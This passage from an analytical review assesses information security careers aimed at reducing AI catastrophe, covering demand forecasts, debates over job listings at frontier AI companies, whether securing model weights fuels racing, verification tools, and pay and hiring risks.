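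Chaver's view is not independent of the 2026 review, since her employer is 80,000 Hours' main funder and 80,000 Hours thanks her in the acknowledgements. But Anthropic's appointments suggest that it also values long experience. Jason Clinton became its security chief in 2023 after more than a decade at Google, according to the Foresight Institute's profile *Jason Clinton*, and his successor came from Netflix. The appointments don't show how much weight Anthropic gave to concern about catastrophe, which an experienced person may also have.

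Overall, skill looks scarcer at the large AI companies, while a small organisation with an unusual mission has more reason to look for someone who understands that mission. 80,000 Hours' argument for recruiting professionals still has a gap. They may well pick up the AI knowledge they need, but that wouldn't necessarily make them care about what a thief might do with a model. The 2026 review lists a focus on catastrophic risks among the things that help, and says few security professionals have one.

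### How the 2019 forecast turned out

Some people had advised against the career because they doubted there would be enough important jobs. In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated that organisations working on catastrophic risk needed between 3 and 15 security experts. They thought the number would more likely than not pass 25 within ten years. They called a need for more than 75 "plausible" if AI projects grew and attacks on them became much more frequent and sophisticated.

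With more than two years of that decade left, demand has almost certainly passed 25. Chaver estimates that 40 to 60 full-time equivalents are already at work, and demand also includes unfilled jobs. Whether demand has passed 75 depends on which jobs count. In a February talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) said that Anthropic's security team had grown from two part-time members in 2022 to a few dozen people, and would soon double. If everyone on such a team counts, Anthropic alone may have passed 75. Chaver's much lower total implies that she left out most of the staff who do routine defensive work at AI companies.

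The forecast was therefore about right on a narrow definition and too cautious on a broad one. But it was a forecast of demand, and growing demand doesn't show that people who retrained because of this advice got the jobs.

### What happened to people who followed the advice

There appear to be no public figures on how many people entered security because of 80,000 Hours, how many of them reached an important organisation or how long it took. 80,000 Hours does track career changes and job placements across all its work. When a forum user asked for more detail about its impact, it replied that much of its data contained personal information or came from other people's analyses that it couldn't share. That is a good reason to withhold individual records, but it wouldn't prevent 80,000 Hours from publishing a total for each career path.

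Ladish said in 2024 that many more people had been approaching him and 80,000 Hours about the field, and that about 100 had come to a gathering at DEF CON, a large hacking conference. This is evidence of interest, but not of how many of them found jobs.

The only individual case on the public record seems to be that of a Google employee whom the 2019 post prompted to apply for a six-month internal placement as a security engineer. The placement was about to start. Someone later asked how the move had gone and where the reader had ended up, but the thread contains no answer.

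## How the path could do little good, or harm

A security specialist can join an important organisation and still achieve very little if its managers don't care much about security. In 2022 Bloomfield warned that many employers have security staff mainly to meet the regulations and standards they need to do business. If they apply those standards without caring about the result, they get "security theatre", which satisfies an auditor without making anyone much safer. Bloomfield thought it fairly common for security professionals to discover that they were making almost no difference.

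Sensible measures can also become security theatre if staff find ways round them. One commenter on Bloomfield's review wanted organisations with powerful AI to keep it on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. Another reader had talked to experts on industrial control systems, who advised against air gaps because staff end up carrying files across on infected USB drives to get their work done. This reader also thought AI research used too much outside data for isolation to be practical. The first commenter, who had worked on an isolated network in the Israeli army, disagreed. That network blocked USB drives but gave staff an approved way to move data, which presumably left them less reason to get round the block.

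Bloomfield warned that established government bureaucracies often resist change, although anyone who does change one can have a very wide effect. Bloomfield advised people in these jobs to ask themselves regularly whether they are making progress.

80,000 Hours admits that work in AI security may become outdated quickly and that specialists may get little useful feedback. Some leaders in AI safety don't realise when their ideas repeat existing cybersecurity work. A specialist working for one of them could build a weak defence and not find out until somebody broke it.

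Good designs may also go unused. Chaver describes a chain in which policy researchers define a problem, engineers build a solution and companies then adopt it. Few organisations outside the AI companies do the engineering, and the security that companies will buy today can fall far short of what would stop a state attacker. She gives two examples of ideas that were taken up. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have drawn on RAND's work on securing model weights in their safety policies. A think tank's proposal for checking the location of AI chips later appeared in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and the chipmaker Nvidia developed it as a feature.

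### Working for a company that seems reckless

The worst result in all these cases is wasted effort. Someone who joins a frontier AI company might instead help it build something dangerous.

Bloomfield considered security a fairly safe choice in this respect. When hackers break into a company, they often hurt other people, such as customers who trusted it with private information, so preventing the attack does good even if the company doesn't. This argument is convincing for customer data but less obviously true of model weights, because protecting them also protects the company's advantage over its competitors.

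80,000 Hours discussed such jobs at length in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially revised in August 2024). Its recommendation is "it's complicated". It thinks the overwhelming majority of roles at these companies bring transformative AI closer and so leave less time to make it safe. Even sales, fundraising and HR roles do this, because they help the company succeed. 80,000 Hours also rejects the argument that someone else would do the job anyway. A company usually offers a job to the applicant it expects to do the work best, so if the work is harmful, the person it hires will probably do more harm than the runner-up.

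Security is one of the exceptions, along with safety research, some governance work and the design of company safety policies. 80,000 Hours would "guess" that securing powerful systems is beneficial no matter how responsible the company is. It surveyed experts for the review, but it offers no separate evidence for this guess. It also discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the companies.

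### The job board dispute of 2024

In spring 2024, several senior safety staff left OpenAI, complaining of a lack of support. The public also learned that OpenAI had used financial pressure to make departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it. On 3 July, the forum user Raemon (2024) argued in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* that effective altruist organisations should stop giving the company free help with recruitment.

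Raemon accepted that some people might do good inside OpenAI, but argued that they would need a clear plan and the strength to resist pressure from colleagues, and that a job board sends people who may have neither. Raemon also thought that finding good security staff should be OpenAI's own problem, but acknowledged that this was less clear-cut than the rest of the case.

Conor Barnes, who runs the board, replied that a listing was not an endorsement. 80,000 Hours had already cut its OpenAI listings to security and direct safety roles. Barnes argued that security staff could do good work even at a company with no concern for human survival, because the company would still want to keep its models from competitors and the world would be better off if the models didn't leak.

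Raemon "(weakly)" disagreed with listing the security jobs, without giving reasons, but called it a reasonable position. Most of the remaining argument was about alignment jobs, which Raemon suspected were often ordinary product research labelled as alignment work. Another commenter argued that anyone good enough for an OpenAI safety job would already know about it, but made an exception for security because a skilled security specialist might never have thought of applying. Barnes later strengthened the warnings on the job board.

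The policy has lasted, and the warnings have become much harsher. In March 2026, 80,000 Hours listed 30 safety, policy and security roles on its *OpenAI* page, under a statement that it did "not recommend almost any roles" there. By November, it listed 38 roles of the same kinds on its *Anthropic* page, where it accused the frontier companies of "gambling with our future" and told readers to take a safety role only if they had a confident case for its impact and had discussed that case with others. A separate site, Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, advertised a job securing OpenAI's data centres as a direct way to have a high impact.

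### Does better security make a race worse?

The main objection to Barnes's assumption that a leak is bad is that the risk of leaks may discourage companies and countries from racing. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a short forum post, argues that a country gains less from winning the race to AGI if its rival can steal the winning model, and the loser has less to fear. Securing the weights would therefore give both sides more reason to hurry. The post presents this effect as plausible rather than likely.

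Another forum user, Jordan, considered the extreme cases of the idea in *Hot Take*. If anyone could steal any model, nobody would make money from training one, and only a philanthropist would pay for AGI. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build AGI could dominate everyone else. Each improvement in security should therefore make investment more attractive.

Jordan also acknowledged a problem with this argument. States could almost certainly steal models from the leading companies already, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion. Investors may expect to earn their money back before a theft does much damage, or they may not be thinking about theft at all. Either way, weak security has not held back investment, so somewhat better security probably won't increase it much.

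In a related debate, one commenter used rough numbers to illustrate how theft could make a race worse. Suppose a country has AI that can do about 90% of AI research, and needs eight months at full speed to reach superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at almost everything. If a rival steals the current model, the leader has to plan for the rival reaching superintelligence in as little as five months. Neither country can check whether the other is working on safety, so both rush. If the theft fails, the rival needs at least another year to build an equivalent model. The leader then has about 17 months before the rival could reach superintelligence, so it can put more than half of its computing power into safety research and still have time to negotiate.

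The commenter invented these numbers, but the example clarifies the disagreement. Security gives the leader more time, which helps only if the leader uses it to work on safety. A reckless company might use it to make its models more powerful. The argument is therefore weakest for the companies Barnes was defending.

Another participant thought the timing of strong security was what mattered. A company might build a model that speeds up its research tenfold, lose it to China and only then get serious protection from the US government. China would keep the model, and both countries would race to build the next one. Anyone who expects governments to eventually secure AI companies therefore has a good reason to want the work finished before the first major theft.

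Strong security can also slow the company that adopts it. The AI policy researcher Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, argued that this delay is a bigger burden on companies than the expense of staff and equipment. A company may also escape the consequences of neglecting security if the public never hears about a breach. According to *Implications of the AI security gap*, defences strong enough to stop a state would slow research a great deal, and might slow safety research even more than work on capabilities. Security staff can't assume that any delay they cause will make AI safer.

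### Concentrated power and pre-emptive attack

A company or government with the only copy of a very powerful model might use it to rule everyone else. Chaver, who wants more people to enter the field, lists this among the reasonable arguments against security work. One participant in the debate about theft thought that people who worry more about coups than about misaligned AI should probably want more AGI projects.

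Theft is a poor way to get them, though, because the best hackers work for powerful states, and a stolen model would give those states more power without giving any to the public. Another commenter suggested looking for ways to give more people political control over a small number of AI systems. Security can help with that if it stops a few insiders from secretly changing a model, but people would still have to decide who should be in charge.

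The other danger is that a rival who can't steal the leader's AI attacks it instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warned that AI projects that upset the balance of power could make war between great powers more likely. They expected states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any attempt at dominance, with methods ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. If good security rules out covert methods, a frightened government may have only violent ones left.

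Nobody has seen this happen, and a successful theft wouldn't necessarily prevent it. A rival with the stolen weights but far fewer chips would still be behind, and might still attack. In *Julian Gewirtz on the AI risks that actually scare Beijing*, an 80,000 Hours interview from autumn 2026, a former White House China policy official called Anthropic's Mythos model the most significant influence on Beijing's thinking about AI risk in the past year or so, and said it had sharpened an old worry about American hacking. Anthropic had announced Mythos publicly, so better security would not have kept Beijing from worrying about it. This suggests that a rival's fear depends at least partly on what the AI can do, not only on whether the rival can get a copy.

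### What would replace the spies?

Spying can also calm a rival by reducing its uncertainty. Suppose two countries are equally advanced, but each sees a 30% chance that the other is well ahead. Both may speed up out of caution, and each will take the other's acceleration as confirmation that it is behind. One participant in the theft debate compared this to the nuclear arms race, in which knowing the size of the other side's arsenal could make both sides feel safer.

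Another participant pointed out an important flaw in the comparison. Copying a model's weights gives a spy the model itself, while counting a country's missiles gives only information about them. That kind of theft has a precedent in nuclear history. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, spying most likely sped up the Soviet atomic bomb, although the Soviet Union could have built one within a few years without it. Even that small gain in time may have mattered strategically.

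A company can protect its weights without hiding how far its research has got. It might let rivals use its best model under supervision, though they would have to trust that it was the best one. Inspections would be more reliable than spying, especially for detecting a broken agreement, because a spy could miss evidence that exists.

The tools for inspection are not ready. In another interview, 80,000 Hours spoke to Tom Milton, whose company Amodo Design builds prototypes for checking how AI chips are being used. One prototype repeats a data centre's work on a separate machine to see whether an approved model can account for all the network traffic. Milton estimated that only about 50 engineers worldwide work on this kind of verification. He said that if the United States and China agreed next month to pause AI training, they would have to shut down data centres to be sure that both were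 complying.

Until that changes, better security may remove some useful information before anything can replace it. That loss would be a better argument for working on verification than for leaving weights easy to steal.

On the whole, the evidence supports Barnes on the security jobs. Criminals and terrorists would face none of the pressures that restrain even a careless company, and the money investors have put into poorly protected companies weakens the argument that theft discourages racing. The case is less certain for rival states, because it depends on how the leader uses its time. The phrase "however responsible the company is" is also too strong, because security reassures business customers and so helps a reckless company sell its products and pay for the next model.

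Someone who considers an employer reckless should also compare the job with others. In autumn 2026, 80,000 Hours asked everyone at the AI companies to reconsider whether their current role was their best opportunity, and to move if it wasn't. For example, a security engineer could work on verification instead, without making any one company more successful.

### Pay, hiring and personal risk

In 2023, 80,000 Hours said information security had "limited personal downsides", since the skills would be useful elsewhere. Bloomfield had cited median American pay of more than $100,000 in 2021.

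That figure and the 35% growth forecast are now out of date. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put median pay for information security analysts at $124,910 in May 2024. It projected 29% job growth from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% across all occupations.

Pay at the top is much higher. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Security Researcher, Agentic AI Threats* (2026) advertised a base salary of $293,000 to $405,000 plus shares. 80,000 Hours reports that even nonprofits and small companies in AI security can match ordinary security salaries, while governments pay less.

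The financial risk is therefore small for an experienced engineer, but a beginner can rely much less on these numbers. The bureau's forecast covers the whole occupation, so employers could create all the expected jobs and still hire few juniors. It also starts from 2024, before AI agents could do much of the work they do now. AI tools already do much of the routine checking that juniors used to learn from. AI security isn't an easy alternative either, because 80,000 Hours says the field has far more junior than senior people.

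Bloomfield's route depends on employers hiring and training beginners. If they use AI for the simple tasks and keep only their experienced staff, a graduate may never get the few years of practice that the later, more important job requires. Employers would eventually run short of experienced people and might start training juniors again, but that would be little help to someone looking for work in 2026.

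High pay and shares that employees receive only if they stay can make it hard to leave an AI company, and 80,000 Hours warns that people may come to take the risks less seriously because their colleagues do. Those who leave may still not be free to speak. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the organisation's podcast, said in autumn 2026 that Google DeepMind had made staff sign contracts forbidding them to criticise Google for the rest of their lives.

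In its review of AI safety careers in American national security, 80,000 Hours warns that entry is slow and much of the work is classified. Most government roles require US citizenship, and many limit how people live and what they can say in public. An engineer who leaves a technology company for such a job may also take a large pay cut. People in these roles also run a serious risk of doing harm, for instance by making a dangerous use of AI look respectable.
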